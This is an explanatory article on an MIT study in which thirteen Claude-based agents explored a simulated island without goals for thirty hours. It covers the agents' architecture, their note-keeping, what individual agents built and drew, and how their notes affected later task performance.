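# The MIT study in which AI agents did better after exploring an island without a goal

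## What the study asked and what a reader needs to know first

In October 2026, six researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI agents do without a goal. They placed thirteen copies of an agent named Eko on a simulated island, each alone in its own copy of the world, and left them running for thirty hours with no task, score or reward. The agents climbed hills, stacked blocks into towers, drew figures on the ground and made up games. The researchers then gave the same four tasks to these agents and to thirteen otherwise identical agents that had never been on the island. The agents that had spent time on the island generally did better on three of the tasks. The two groups did about equally well on the fourth, building the tallest tower.

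The authors are Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli, Daniel Durbin, Jacob Andreas, Daniela Rus and Phillip Isola. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, which has released several newer models since. How surprising the result is depends a good deal on what such an agent consists of and how it can remember anything.

### Models, agents and memory

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. It uses a neural network, which is a very large number of simple calculating units connected to one another. Each connection has a strength, which is a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, calls these numbers weights. Developers set the weights with an algorithm rather than by hand. They show the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the algorithm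 shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the real next word more probable. After billions or trillions of such examples, the model continues text fluently. It can also state many facts, which, as Anthropic explains in a lesson for its users, it picked up as a side effect of learning to predict text.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. If someone tells the model something new today, its weights stay the same, and it will have no trace of the information tomorrow. Cloos and colleagues did no further training, so the Claude Opus 4.7 that ran the agents had the same weights in their thirtieth hour as in their first.

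Besides its weights, a model can use only the text in its context window, which holds everything it can refer to while it writes a reply, including the reply so far. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* likens it to a working memory. For Claude Opus 4.7 the limit is a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several long novels. But accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, and once the window is full, some of the text has to be removed.

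On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that treats some of that text as commands. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before writing its next command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, web browsers and a computer interface among the tools that developers connect to models. It also describes agents as systems that developers design to pursue goals, which users often supply in ordinary language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent in its glossary as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Both definitions include goals, and the MIT experiment consists largely of not giving the agent one.

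Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a coding assistant, a commercial agent for writing and running programs. A programmer would normally describe a fault to it, and it would read the files, change them and run tests until the fault was gone. Cloos and colleagues gave it a simulated body instead. It still typed commands into a terminal, but they went to a server running the island, and the replies listed objects and their positions instead of test results. Each of the thirteen Ekos, as the researchers call them, combines Claude Code with a simulated body and a folder of text files where the agent can keep notes.

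Those files are the most important part of the design because the researchers reset every agent once an hour, which emptied its context window and returned the island to its starting state. They had found that after a few hours of continuous running, an agent grew less active and often fell into loops of doing nothing, and that a fresh start helped. The thirty hours were therefore thirty sessions of one hour each. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026), an early press report, wrongly calls them uninterrupted.

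Several agents discovered that throwing the island's one large rock hard enough produces new cubes. Suppose an agent learns this in its second hour. For the rest of that hour, the discovery stays in the context window, along with the failed throws that came before it, and the agent can use it at once. When the hour ends, the context and the new cubes are gone, and the weights contain nothing about this rock because they date from before the agent touched it. The standing instructions include the warning "Anything not in your workspace will be forgotten." If the agent wrote nothing down, it starts its third hour from the same position as its first, and thirty hours on the island amount to repeating one hour thirty times with different luck. If it wrote the discovery down, the software puts the note into the new context, and the agent can begin its third hour by throwing the rock.

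"Learning" has an unusual meaning here. In most of machine learning, a system has learned something when its weights have changed. If an Eko learns, it does so roughly as an office would if its entire staff were replaced every evening and left a good handbook for the next.

### Learning from examples, learning from rewards

Developers usually show a learning machine which behaviour they want in one of two ways. The first is to give it examples to imitate. To teach tower-building this way, a person could steer the agent's body around the island, stack a few hundred towers and record every move. Training would then adjust the model's weights until it was very likely to make the same moves in the same situations. Training a model to predict the next word of human text is also imitation, on a much larger scale. Developers often follow it with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model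 on chosen examples from a single field.

The alternative, reinforcement learning, is to let the machine try things and reward it for results, without having to show it a tower. A program counts the blocks in whatever the machine has built and uses the count as a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score can also come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from other automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. A machine trained on rewards can do better than any example its makers could have given it. But it improves at what the score measures, and a person had to decide that the score should measure towers.

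Either way, the direction comes from outside the system. Wright explains to general readers that people set both a machine-learning system's goals and its criteria for success and failure. The researchers thought what was missing was "a machine that can learn by itself", with no outside intelligence supplying demonstrations or rewards. Norelli, one of the lead authors, said this to *MIT Technology Review*, according to a summary of the article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

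The researchers took an agent that was already capable, gave it nothing to copy and nothing to maximise, and watched what it did. They also wanted to know whether the experience would leave it able to do anything it could not do before. The agent could easily have done something dull, such as waiting for orders, repeating one action for hours, or picking a single objective and pursuing it to the end of the run. Cloos told Wright that the team wanted as few constraints as possible because they wanted to see how an agent behaves when nobody instructs it.

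The study's question concerns an agent that is "already capable", and that qualification matters. Before Claude Opus 4.7 reached the island, it had been trained with the examples and rewards that were missing from the thirty hours of the experiment. It had also absorbed a vast amount of human writing, in which people stack things, keep records and play basketball. Isola told *MIT Technology Review*, as *Media Monitor* relays it, that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play"; it had learned from human culture, and engineers at Anthropic had trained it before anyone put it on an island. The experiment therefore cannot show what a system without that history would do.

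The other qualification is that the agents were given a few instructions. *Is this Machine Playing?*, the project's web page, sums up the starting conditions as "a curious disposition and no goal". The researchers supplied that disposition in a text file that describes the agent as naturally curious and easily bored. Software also asked the agent to continue each time it stopped. Neither the file nor the requests named an activity, but they did discourage sitting still, and an agent with different instructions might have been content to do that.

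### Three claims that need different evidence

Cloos and colleagues claim that the agents generate activities of their own, that these activities look like play, and that they improve what the agents can do later. Someone could accept any one of these claims and doubt the others, though they are easy to confuse because all three draw on the same set of recordings.

There is little dispute about what the agents did, because the researchers recorded the state of the island at every step of the simulation, along with the agents' written reasoning and every change to their files. It is harder to establish that the activities were the agents' own. If a file tells an agent that it gets bored easily and the agent then invents a game, more recordings of the same kind would not reveal how much of the game came from the file. It helps to remove parts of the instructions, or swap the model for another,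 and see which behaviour remains. The researchers ran both kinds of comparison.

The claim about play depends on the definition of play. Cloos and colleagues draw on older writing about people and animals, by the historian Johan Huizinga and the psychologist Gordon Burghardt among others, and look for four signs of play in the recordings, such as self-made rules and make-believe. They mean to describe behaviour and say they have not identified the mechanisms that produce it. A reader can therefore accept every description of what an agent did on the island and still deny that it was playing, on the grounds that play requires something inside the player that no recording of its movements could reveal.

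Later performance is the easiest of the three to test, because it yields scores. The agents that had been on the island and the newcomers shared the same model, weights and software; only the contents of their files differed. If one group reliably scores higher, the cause has to be in the notes. This design can show whether time on the island was useful, but not whether playing was. An agent that spent thirty hours measuring the island, without a single game or drawing, might have written notes just as good or better, and a comparison with newcomers can't rule that out.

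Agent 12, one of the thirteen, shows that an agent can support one of the claims without supporting another. It drew a figure on the ground in twenty-five sessions in a row, each time checking its list of earlier drawings and choosing a shape that was not yet on it: a butterfly, an hourglass, a sailboat to go with an anchor. This is about as good as any evidence of playful behaviour in the study. But the agent never recorded how to jump onto a raised platform, and it never got onto one in thirty hours of exploring or in the tests that followed.

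When the press covered the study in mid-October, the headlines focused on the games and drawings, and the test results came further down. But the results made it a story about machine learning as well as a curiosity. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, *MIT Technology Review* presented the experiment as a hint of a third approach to training, alongside imitation and reward. That description depends on the later gains, because if the thirteen agents had invented games and learned nothing from them, nobody would have had reason to call it training.

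## How the agent and its island were built

An Eko consists of Claude Code, a body, a folder of notes, and a program that Cloos and colleagues added to start it and keep it running. They didn't modify Claude Code, which kept its usual tools and Anthropic's built-in instructions, but they added instructions of their own. Because the assistant controls the body through the terminal, the researchers could also replace Claude Code with coding assistants from OpenAI and Moonshot AI without changing the island.

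### One hour, from "Begin" to the reset

Every session opens with a one-word message, "Begin", from a program called the orchestrator. The first message to Claude Code ordinarily comes from a programmer and describes a job, but here the orchestrator takes the user's place for all thirty hours and never describes one. In the tests that followed free exploration, the researchers replaced "Begin" with a description of a goal.

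When "Begin" arrives, the context window already contains the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any message from a user. The part the researchers wrote starts: "You are a being living in your world. Your name is Eko." It explains the folder, tells the agent to read the files there at the start of each session, and encourages it to revise them from time to time. The software then adds the full text of SOUL.md and the semantic memory file, but only the date and a one-sentence summary of each entry in the episodic memory file. The agent has to open that file to learn more about something it did ten hours earlier.

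Next, the agent has to find out what its body can do, because the list of commands is not in the context. The system prompt contains a terminal command that downloads the list, a text file named API.md, from the server running the island. API.md describes the requests that the server accepts, including those for sending an action, getting an observation, and sending and reading chat messages. The chat requests are useful only when several agents share a world. Each Eko was alone, so no other agent could answer when Agent 10 announced a new monument in the chat.

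From then on, the agent sends a command, reads the reply, reasons about it in writing and sends another. The island keeps running in real time while the model thinks, which hardly matters for walking and stacking but matters a great deal for quick actions. Agent 9 noted that the last hop onto one of the high platforms works only if the move command comes about 0.12 seconds after the jump command. A language model cannot read a reply and write a new command that fast, but it can use Claude Code, a programming tool, to write a short program that sends the two commands 0.12 seconds apart. The agents saved many such programs in their folders and reused them in later sessions.

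Coding assistants work in turns, as chatbots do. When the model judges that it has finished, it ends its turn and waits for the user. Cloos and colleagues report that this happened frequently. Each time, the orchestrator replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The system prompt explains that this reply is automatic and warns the agent not to waste time in an endless exchange with it. The agent can still respond without moving its body, and for a while some agents answered each request with a single full stop.

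The automatic reply is about as neutral as such a request can be, but it is still a request. The experiment could not have run without it, because Claude Code would have ended its first turn and waited for a user. The study therefore tested what an agent does when it is repeatedly asked to continue, which is a slightly different question from what it does when left alone.

Five minutes before the hour is up, the orchestrator sends one more message: "You will be reset in 5 minutes. Update your workspace memory files now." The researchers exclude these last minutes when they classify the agents' activities. After the reset, a new session opens with "Begin". Because the reset also restores the island, no construction can take longer than an hour. To continue a project in the next session, an agent must describe it in its notes and build it again.

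The resets were meant to prevent the idling that otherwise set in after a few hours. Compaction, which coding assistants use when a context gets too full, did not stop the idling. In compaction, the software replaces a long conversation with a summary and the model continues from there. Cloos and colleagues don't explain why this failed, but one guess is that a model tends to continue whatever pattern its context contains, and a reset removes the pattern by starting a new context. After forty idle replies, another is likely, and a summary saying that the agent has been resting may not help much.

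The researchers expect to need this kind of help less as agents get better at long stretches of work. Some of the variety in the thirty hours may come from the thirty fresh starts. It is hard to tell how much, because the researchers' comparisons change the instructions and the model but keep the resets.

The thirty hours are clock time, so they include a few short periods when a model provider's service was down. The runs in the paper cost about $8,000 in total model usage fees.

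### SOUL.md and the two memory files

The format and style of SOUL.md come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The body is a lobster, which Wright thinks is probably a reference to OpenClaw's earlier name, Clawdbot.

The file opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The most important lines for the experiment, under the heading "Core Truths," are "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and "You love exploring and learning new things." Another line describes the agent as hating to act blindly and always wanting to observe its surroundings.

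Most of the remaining instructions concern tone. The researchers encourage the agent to have strong opinions, to joke, and to swear when the occasion deserves it, giving "holy shit" as an example. One agent wrote "Holy shit" when it first saw a thrown rock produce a new cube, and another wrote it in capitals after juggling two blocks. Because the phrase was in their instructions, these exclamations are almost useless as evidence that the agents were excited.

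SOUL.md ends with a note that the agent may read the file but not change it. The agent fills the memory files itself. The researchers divided these files using the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1972 distinction between memory for events (episodic) and general knowledge (semantic). Someone who remembers burning a hand on a stove has an episodic memory, but they can also have the semantic knowledge that stoves are hot without recalling any particular burn.

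Each entry in the episodic memory file has a time, a short one-sentence summary and a paragraph of detail. The agent is supposed to write entries after the event, never as plans, and to leave out individual movements and coordinates. It may add entries but not rewrite or delete old ones. Lessons go in the semantic memory file. If an agent spends half an hour failing to climb a platform and then discovers how to do it, it should record the failed attempts in the episodic file and the method in the semantic one.

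The researchers wrote much more about the semantic memory file, which is headed "What I Know and I Can Do" and is meant to "guide future behavior". They ask the agent to imagine its future self as a reader who will "arrive cold, with none of the context you have now", and to rewrite anything such a reader might misunderstand. The file should contain only durable information, such as a reliable route up a platform, and not details like the body's present position, which is worthless an hour later. The agent should keep everything about one topic together and may include short pieces of program code that are likely to help.

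The agent should also mark how far it trusts each note. The template suggests four labels: "verified" for what the agent has tested, "fact" for stable features of the world, "mistake" for errors to avoid, and "hypothesis" for guesses, along with what would confirm or refute them. When a belief turns out to be wrong, the agent should replace it immediately and not keep the old version, because the history belongs in the other file. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the agent's own judgement, since nobody checks whether a note marked "verified" is true.

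Most of the text the researchers wrote for the agent is about keeping notes. They let the agent choose its own activities but told it to turn the results into techniques that a newcomer could use. Such techniques are close to what would help in a later test. An agent that kept only a diary might have played the same games and learned much less from them.

The newcomers, which the researchers call 0-hour agents, had the same templates. That keeps the comparison fair, but the experience the tests measure combines free exploration with rather disciplined note-taking. The researchers removed SOUL.md from some runs but kept both memory templates, so those runs cannot separate the effect of exploration from that of note-taking.

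### The island and its rules

Cloos and colleagues describe the island on the project's web page as 110 metres in size. Sea surrounds it, and flat-topped platforms of different heights stand on it. According to agent 9's notes, the platform called Summit rises to 10 metres, the Peak to 11 and the Spire to 20. The Spire is a square column four metres across. Wright reports that the designers deliberately left its top just out of reach.

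In Agent 9's measurements, a jump from the Summit raised its feet by about 6.7 metres, to a height of 16.67 metres, more than three metres short of the Spire's top. Placing the rock on the Summit as a step adds 2.1 metres. A cube on top of the rock adds another 0.75 metres, but a jump from there peaks at 19.52 metres, still 48 centimetres too low. With a second cube, the agent clears the edge.

The designers of the island made climbing the Spire an obvious thing to try, even without a score. Its tallest column is slightly too high to jump onto and stands among objects that would make a good step. The agent also sees the names Spire, Summit and Peak in every observation, and a model that has read many accounts of mountaineering will probably associate those words with climbing. Nobody tells the agent to climb the Spire, so in that sense the decision is its own.

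Each session starts with fourteen objects that an agent can carry: twelve cubes in a loose cluster, a large rock on one of the lower platforms, and a golden ring. The agent can also stack them, climb on them, turn them to any angle and throw them. They fall, collide and topple as solid objects would. The designers added one rule of their own, that a hard impact of the rock creates up to eight new cubes. The agent's instructions do not mention this rule, so an agent learns of it by handling the rock roughly and noticing that the list of objects has grown.

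If the agent falls into the sea, the server returns it to its starting point near the centre of the island. Anything else that falls in is lost until the next hourly reset, which is the worst consequence a mistake can have.

The agent controls its body with six commands.

| Command | What the agent specifies | Limits | Reasons for failure that the server can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveTo | A position | The body walks in a straight line and stops at obstacles | None |
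| Jump | Nothing | | None |
| Stop | Nothing | | None |
| Pickup | The position of an object | Within 6 metres; one object at a time | Hands already full, no position given, out of range, nothing there |
| Place | A position and, if wanted, a rotation | Within 7 metres; the space must be free | Hands empty, no position given, out of range, invalid rotation, space occupied |
| Throw | A direction and a speed | At most 10 metres per second | Hands empty, no direction given, invalid direction |

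A throw also gives the object a fixed upward push and part of the thrower's own motion, which several agents worked out for themselves. Agents had trouble more often with the actions whose last column is empty. If the body walks into a wall, the agent gets no message. It has to ask for another observation, see that its position has not changed and work out what is in the way.

### From one cube to a tower

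Eko receives no images. An observation is a long piece of text in JSON, a common format in which programs exchange labelled values. It gives the position of the agent's body, the result of its last action, and an entry for every object on the island, with its name, shape, colour, size, position and rotation. Shortened to the essentials, the entry for one low platform reads:

```
"name": "SmallPlateau"
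"position": [-30.0, 1.0, 28.0]
"size": [10.0, 2.0, 8.0]
"anchored": true
```

The middle number in each list is vertical, and the other two are horizontal. "Anchored" means that nothing can move the platform. The position is that of the object's centre, so this platform, which is 2 metres high with its centre 1 metre up, stands on the ground and has its flat top at 2 metres. An agent has to do this arithmetic for every surface it wants to stand on, though it can write a program to pick out the entries it needs.

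Every observation covers the whole island, so an agent has the Spire's location and height from the first minute. By exploring, an Eko mostly learns what it can do with things it can already locate. This partly supports Wright's comparison of the agent to a newborn, since it starts with no experience of using a body.

One of the 0-hour agents in the later tests left a good record of these first steps. Its body was at the centre of the island, at [0, 2.55, 0], and the cubes lay around [15, 0.37, -1.5], some fifteen metres away. To pick one up, an agent sends the server a command of this form:

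```
{"type": "Pickup", "data": {"position": [15, 0.37, -1.5]}}
```

The agent tried to pick up a cube from too far away. At first the result field still contained the word "Ready", which gave the agent no useful information. Then it found the message PickupFailed:OutOfRange. It walked closer, repeated the command and got PickupSuccess. The cube was now above its head, at a height of 6.05 metres.

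The agent then had to put the cube down. It first chose the spot where it was standing and received PlaceFailed:Occupied, because its own body filled the space. It picked a spot further away, found a low platform in its path, walked around the platform and tried again. This time it received PlaceSuccess, and the cube came to rest on the ground.

Each cube is 0.75 metres high, so the centre of a cube on the ground is at half of that, 0.375 metres. Every further cube adds 0.75, and the centre of the *n*th cube in a tower is at

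0.375 + 0.75 × (*n* − 1) metres.

For the second cube this gives 1.125, and the agent reported placing it at 1.12, resting on the first. It added three more at 1.87, 2.62 and 3.37, making a tower of five cubes 3.75 metres tall.

When the agent started its second tower, it asked for the first cube at a height of exactly 0.375, and the command failed. When it asked for a height of 1.0, the command worked and the cube dropped to the ground. The first command probably failed because a cube at exactly 0.375 already touches the ground and the server counts the space as occupied. A little later, another cube landed beside the tower instead of on it. The height has to be right because the server only releases a cube at the requested position and then lets it fall. To know whether a cube has stayed on the tower, the agent must look up its position afterwards.

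The same agent also drew a conclusion that looks wrong. After its first successful placement, it decided that the command had worked because it included a rotation. But agent 12 wrote a program that places cubes without giving a rotation, and the server has an error message for a missing position but none for a missing rotation. Something else probably caused the earlier failure. Late in the hour, the agent noticed that an "Occupied" message was the delayed result of a previous command. An agent that reads the result field too soon can easily mistake the cause of a success or failure, and a mistaken rule in the semantic memory file carries over to the next session.

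In its nineteenth hour, Agent 12 wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree on the ground, and this program deals with most of these difficulties. After every command to pick up or place a cube, it waits 1.5 seconds before reading the result. If a pickup fails, it moves the body closer and tries once more. When the body walks somewhere, the program checks its position every second and gives up after a set time, which makes up for the missing error messages. It sets each cube's height to 0.5 metres, safely clear of the ground, and takes the body around the part of the tree already there. If a cube cannot go where it should, the program sends the body to put it down elsewhere, to free its hands for the next attempt.

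### Clawblox, the engine underneath

The island runs on Clawblox, a simulation engine that the researchers built for the study and released as open source. Its core is written in Rust, a programming language known for speed, and uses an existing library called Rapier to calculate how solid objects move and collide. The worlds are separate scripts in Luau, a small language from the game platform Roblox, so someone could create an island with different objects or rules by writing a new script, without changing the core.

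The game engine, Clawblox, can draw its worlds in a web browser, but it runs without a display for long experiments. Agents reach it through HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, so any coding assistant with a terminal can take part without special tools. The engine can also include images in its observations and put several agents in one world, but the researchers used neither feature. They sealed each agent off from the internet, the other runs and the island's source code.

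Clawblox saves every run in a database file, including each command the agent sent. To save space, the engine stores the complete state of the island only once every sixty steps and records the changes in between. To show a particular moment, the replay program loads the last complete state before it and applies the changes since then. A viewer can jump to any point, slow the recording down or skip the idle stretches. The researchers can also line up the replay with the agent's transcript.

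The project's web page has a viewer for these recordings. Selecting a line of the transcript moves the replay to that moment, which makes the agents' own accounts much easier to check. For example, when agent 9 writes "I'M ON THE SPIRE" in the closing minutes of its first session, a reader can select that line and see where its body is.

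## What the thirteen agents did in thirty hours

Thirteen agents ran for thirty hours each, leaving 390 hours of recordings. Cloos and colleagues began by replaying runs and noting what the agents kept doing, then turned their notes into a fixed list of activities. They could also read what the agents were trying to do, because the agents wrote it down in English.

The researchers then gave the transcripts to Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that ran the agents, and asked it to divide each hour into stretches and give each one a label from the list.

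| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Building | Tower, tall tower (ten or more cubes), stairs, pyramid, structure |
| Ground pattern | Drawing, mandala, constellation, spiral, letter |
| Sport | Basketball, bowling, ring tossing, juggling |
| Climbing | Spire, Peak |
| Experiment | Jumping onto platforms, throwing in mid-jump, rock-shattering, jumping before placing a cube |

Each category also has an "other" label for whatever fits none of these. Three more labels cover the rest of the time: "workspace" when an agent only edits its files, "resting" when it deliberately pauses, and "unavailable" when the model provider's service fails.

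The stretches must fill the hour without gaps, and the labelling model merges any that are shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring stretch. It must label each stretch by what the agent is physically doing, not why, so an agent that climbs the Spire to test an idea about jumping counts as climbing.

The timelines make it easy to compare thirteen long runs, but they omit a lot of detail. A four-minute game is counted as part of the activity before or after it. The list has no label for walking, although several agents crossed the island only to look at something they had built. Butterflies and sailboats are both labeled "drawing", so an agent that draws something new every hour can appear to be doing the same thing all day. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list limits how much variety they can detect. They report no comparison of the labels with a human reader's.

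They also had Claude Opus 4.7 list the activities and techniques in each agent's final memory files, which show what an agent recorded but not necessarily what it did. They had a language model compile a catalogue of episodes, with a short account of each. Most of what follows about individual agents comes from that catalogue. The accounts are vivid, and the model may have added some of the drama, but each cites the transcript lines it relies on.

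### Agent 9

Agent 9 set out for the Spire in its first hour. It kept getting stuck against the platform walls, so it gave up and laid a circle of eight cubes around its starting point, with the golden ring in the middle. For the rest of the hour it borrowed cubes from the circle for throwing experiments and returned each one, because it "shouldn't leave the monument broken".

In its notes for the second hour, the agent stated as fact that the rock could not be placed. (Cloos and colleagues count sessions from zero on the project's web page, so this hour is session 1 there.) It tried again anyway, asking for a higher position, and the command worked. The agent carried the rock up to the Summit, the platform beside the Spire, jumped from it and fell short. It then fetched two cubes, stacked them on the rock and reached the top. Afterward it went back for the ring and carried that up too. The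 ring is nearly as wide as the Spire's top, and the server rejected every attempt to place it, so the agent released it with a very gentle downward throw. The ring came to rest tilted over the edge.

In the third hour the agent found that throwing the rock hard produces new cubes. It repeated the throw three times, watching the number of cubes rise, and concluded that it had "a block-manufacturing tool". It had already arranged eight cubes as a compass, and it used the new ones to lay a second ring around them.

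The agent began its fourth hour by writing that it wanted "to do something more personal", and spent nearly all of it spelling EKO on the ground. It planned each letter on a grid three cubes wide and five high. The name took thirty-one cubes, the original twelve and nineteen more from the rock. The half-finished letters got in the way of its body, and it could not place cubes in the last two positions of the O until it moved the target by a tenth of a metre. The agent then climbed a nearby platform called the Ridge to look at the finished name from above. It later called the name a monument to "who I am", according to the project's web page.

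An hour later the agent threw the ring gently, saw it land a few metres away, then threw it harder and lost it over the edge into the sea. It made more cubes with the rock and built a heart at its starting point as a memorial. The heart needed twenty cubes and the agent had twenty-one, so it put the spare one at the side, then made another to match. The catalogue describes the result as a heart with twin teardrops.

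The next reset brought the ring back, and in the tenth hour the agent laid it flat on the Ridge to use as a basketball hoop. It threw cubes from a fixed spot on the ground and got two through. A longer shot fell six metres short. It climbed up to try a dunk, but the cube came to rest on another one instead of dropping through. The agent then stopped playing basketball and tried to build as tall a tower as it could inside the hoop, but the tower fell at three pieces.

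In the eleventh hour, the agent wrote a program to set up ten cubes in a triangle for bowling, then rolled the rock at them from a line it had chosen. The first roll scattered seven. Later that hour, it tried to put the ring around its body, but the server rejected the command. So it placed the ring on its starting point, walked off the edge of the island and reappeared inside the ring.

From the fifteenth hour on, the agent ran some physics tests and walked about a lot, but it mostly laid patterns on the ground, nearly always a new one each hour. The first was a sundial with twelve cubes for the hours and the rock and ring in the centre. The agent noted that nothing on the island casts a real shadow and kept building. In four consecutive hours it made a five-pointed star, a three-armed figure, a six-pointed star and an eight-sided figure. When it made the six-pointed star, it wrote that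 it had now completed the symmetries from three to six, counting the four-armed figures it had made earlier. It also invented a rule that it had to visit its patterns by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground, and it followed this rule in eight of its last eleven hours.

In the twenty-fifth hour, the agent built constellations. Orion used up all twelve cubes. To get more, the agent took apart the star it had built for Sirius, threw the rock that had been part of it, and used the new cubes for the Big Dipper. It then built Cassiopeia and the Southern Cross, and wrote, "Tonight I built the night sky." Two hours later it ran out of cubes again while building a solar system, so it dismantled the Sun and made one of the fragments into Pluto. Afterward, it rebuilt the Sun in the same place and made a leftover fragment into the Moon.

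The agent's last project was a tree, with the rock and stacked cubes as the trunk and the ring as the crown. The trunk collapsed under the ring. The agent left the roots in place, counted the fallen cubes as petals and renamed the whole thing a compass.

### Agent 12

Agent 12 started with a similar ambition. In its first hour it walked 55 metres to pick up the ring and carried it towards the Spire to plant on top as a flag. At the foot of the rock it tried a jump, measured a rise of two centimetres and wrongly concluded that jumping was useless. It threw the ring instead, but the ring landed on a different platform. The agent called the ring a monument and went to find cubes to throw up beside it.

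Over the first three hours it put objects on platforms that it never stood on. By the end it had put a cube on each of the four steps up to the Peak, placing the lower two from the ground and throwing the higher two. It then walked the length of the island to the foot of the Spire, which by its own measurements was out of reach of any throw, and posted a note about the difference.

Agent 12 drew a compass and a clock face in its early hours. In the fifth hour it read its old clock-building program, decided that it had made enough clocks and drew a large letter E. It then made "OK", with the ring as the O, followed by a small Stonehenge, "HI!", a comet, a spiral and a heart. In the twelfth hour it wrote its own name using eleven cubes and the ring. Agent 9 had also written its own name, using thirty-one cubes. The catalogue has a new figure for every hour from the fifth to the thirtieth except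 the eighteenth.

This is nearly one solid colour on the timeline, which doesn't show how much trouble the drawings caused. Every cube the agent placed was an obstacle, and the agent repeatedly walled itself in. It got out of the heart through a gap at the bottom. It left a half-built crescent moon by lifting a cube it had just placed, stepping out and putting the cube back.

The agent could also get trapped in the cluster where the cubes start. In the twenty-second hour, after two failed attempts to build an anchor, it picked up the cubes one by one and threw them far to the south, then collected them from open ground as it needed them. It began its later figures the same way, and built the butterfly, a musical note and then the crown with almost no failures. In the last hour, it got stuck again inside the figure of a fish.

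Agent 12 was therefore learning, but only in a narrow field. It got better at drawing with cubes by working out changes to its method and keeping them, while the rest of the island remained inaccessible to it.

### The single dots

The timelines contain stretches of rest, which media accounts tend to leave out, and Cloos and colleagues single out agents 11 and 12 for the length of theirs. Leong (2026), for example, wrote in *Researchers Leave AI Stranded On A Virtual Island With Strange Results* that the agent "did not sit idle or break down into repetitive loops", which is true of most of agent 9's run.

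During a rest, an agent stays where it is and answers the automatic requests with little more than dots. In its seventeenth hour, for example, agent 9 finished a spiral galaxy, wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy", then sent one dot after another. The researchers call this resting because the agents often describe it as a deliberate break.

The description may be accurate, but a model that had run out of things to do would produce the same dots, and it might well call them a rest because a person would. The standing instructions also discourage long exchanges with the automatic reply, and a dot is about the shortest answer available. The timelines omit pauses shorter than five minutes.

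At least one long pause ended without a reset. In its twenty-eighth hour, after hundreds of nearly empty turns, agent 11 reconsidered a conclusion in its notes that the rock could not be put on a certain platform. It noticed that it had only tried throwing the rock there, never placing it. It climbed down, fetched the rock and tried four positions from the ground. When all four failed, it set off to carry the rock up by another route, but the software compacted its context on the way and the agent never resumed the attempt.

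### Thirteen different histories

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire. Agent 9 got there in its second hour and agents 1 and 10 in their fifth, but agent 11 spent twenty-nine hours throwing things at the Spire before climbing it in the thirtieth. Five used the rock as a step, and the other three, agents 3, 4 and 6, stacked a column of cubes against the side. Agent 13 didn't reach the top, although it landed cubes on the Spire many times and once dropped one through the ring up there.

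Only four agents built a column of ten or more cubes. Agent 6 did so in its second hour, agent 3 in its ninth and agent 2 in its fifteenth. The other nine had enough cubes every hour to build one but didn't. The agents differed less in the techniques they recorded than in what they achieved. Every agent except agent 12 recorded how to combine a jump with a move to get onto a platform, and almost all recorded that the rock makes cubes. Seven recorded the mid-jump throw.

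Several agents also developed their own projects and returned to them for hours. Agent 13 decided in its third hour to put an object on each of the island's eleven platforms, called this the Grand Slam, and did it again in about a dozen later sessions. Agent 11 put the rock, the ring and a cube together on one platform after another, called each set a "Trinity", and had counted seven by its twenty-fifth hour.

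All thirteen agents had the same island, files and model, so Cloos and colleagues conclude that the world can't explain the differences between them. They don't trace the cause, but chance is a likely one. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and events on the island continue while they write, so two agents will soon throw a cube differently or notice different things. In most experiments such accidents would average out over thirty hours, but these agents wrote them down, so their effects could last.

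An agent begins each new hour by reading the files, and if it finds a list of twenty drawings there, it has a reason to add another. By the middle of the run, many of the agents were in effect following assignments they had written themselves. None of the paper's experiments tests how strongly the notes influence an agent, which could be done by starting several copies from the same half-filled files and seeing whether they continue the same project.

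The agents' histories differ more than their ideas. Agents 9 and 12 never had any contact, but both made a compass, a clock or sundial, a stone circle, a star, a spiral and a comet, and both spelled their name. This overlap is much less surprising given that both ran on the same model, trained on the same body of human writing. Chance and the notes seem to have determined which familiar ideas an agent took up, and for how long.

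On the project's web page, Cloos and colleagues say that the agents "specialised" and credit one with "a sophisticated taste for drawing patterns on the ground". Agent 12 fits that description, but it had convinced itself that it could not climb, so it had little besides the ground to work on. Taste may have mattered too, because agent 9 could go anywhere on the island and still spent most of its last sixteen hours arranging cubes on the ground.

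## How written notes helped and misled the agents

In the tests after free exploration, every agent got one hour in a fresh copy of the world. The agents that had already spent thirty hours on the island differed from the newcomers only in their memory files, so they could carry over what they had learned only as text.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) contrasts such notes unfavourably with knowledge stored in the weights. Notes are very convenient for experimenters, though, because anyone with a text editor can remove a fact from them. Researchers have edited single facts in a network's weights, but this takes specialised methods.

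The software put the notes into the system prompt, as it had in every session on the island, so an agent that had explored for thirty hours (a 30-hour agent) had its techniques in the prompt before it received its task. If an agent rewrites a file halfway through the hour, the new version enters the prompt only at the next session.

### Agent 9's route up the Spire

The most elaborate note that Cloos and colleagues reproduce is agent 9's route to the top of the Spire, in ten numbered steps. The agent fetches the rock from its low platform and carries it across three other platforms to the Summit. It must approach the first of these from the east, because it gets stuck if it comes from the north carrying the rock. On the Summit, it stands at one specified position and places the rock at another. Then it jumps off the southern edge, which is harmless, and goes back for a cube. It makes the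 same trip for a second cube and stacks both on the rock.

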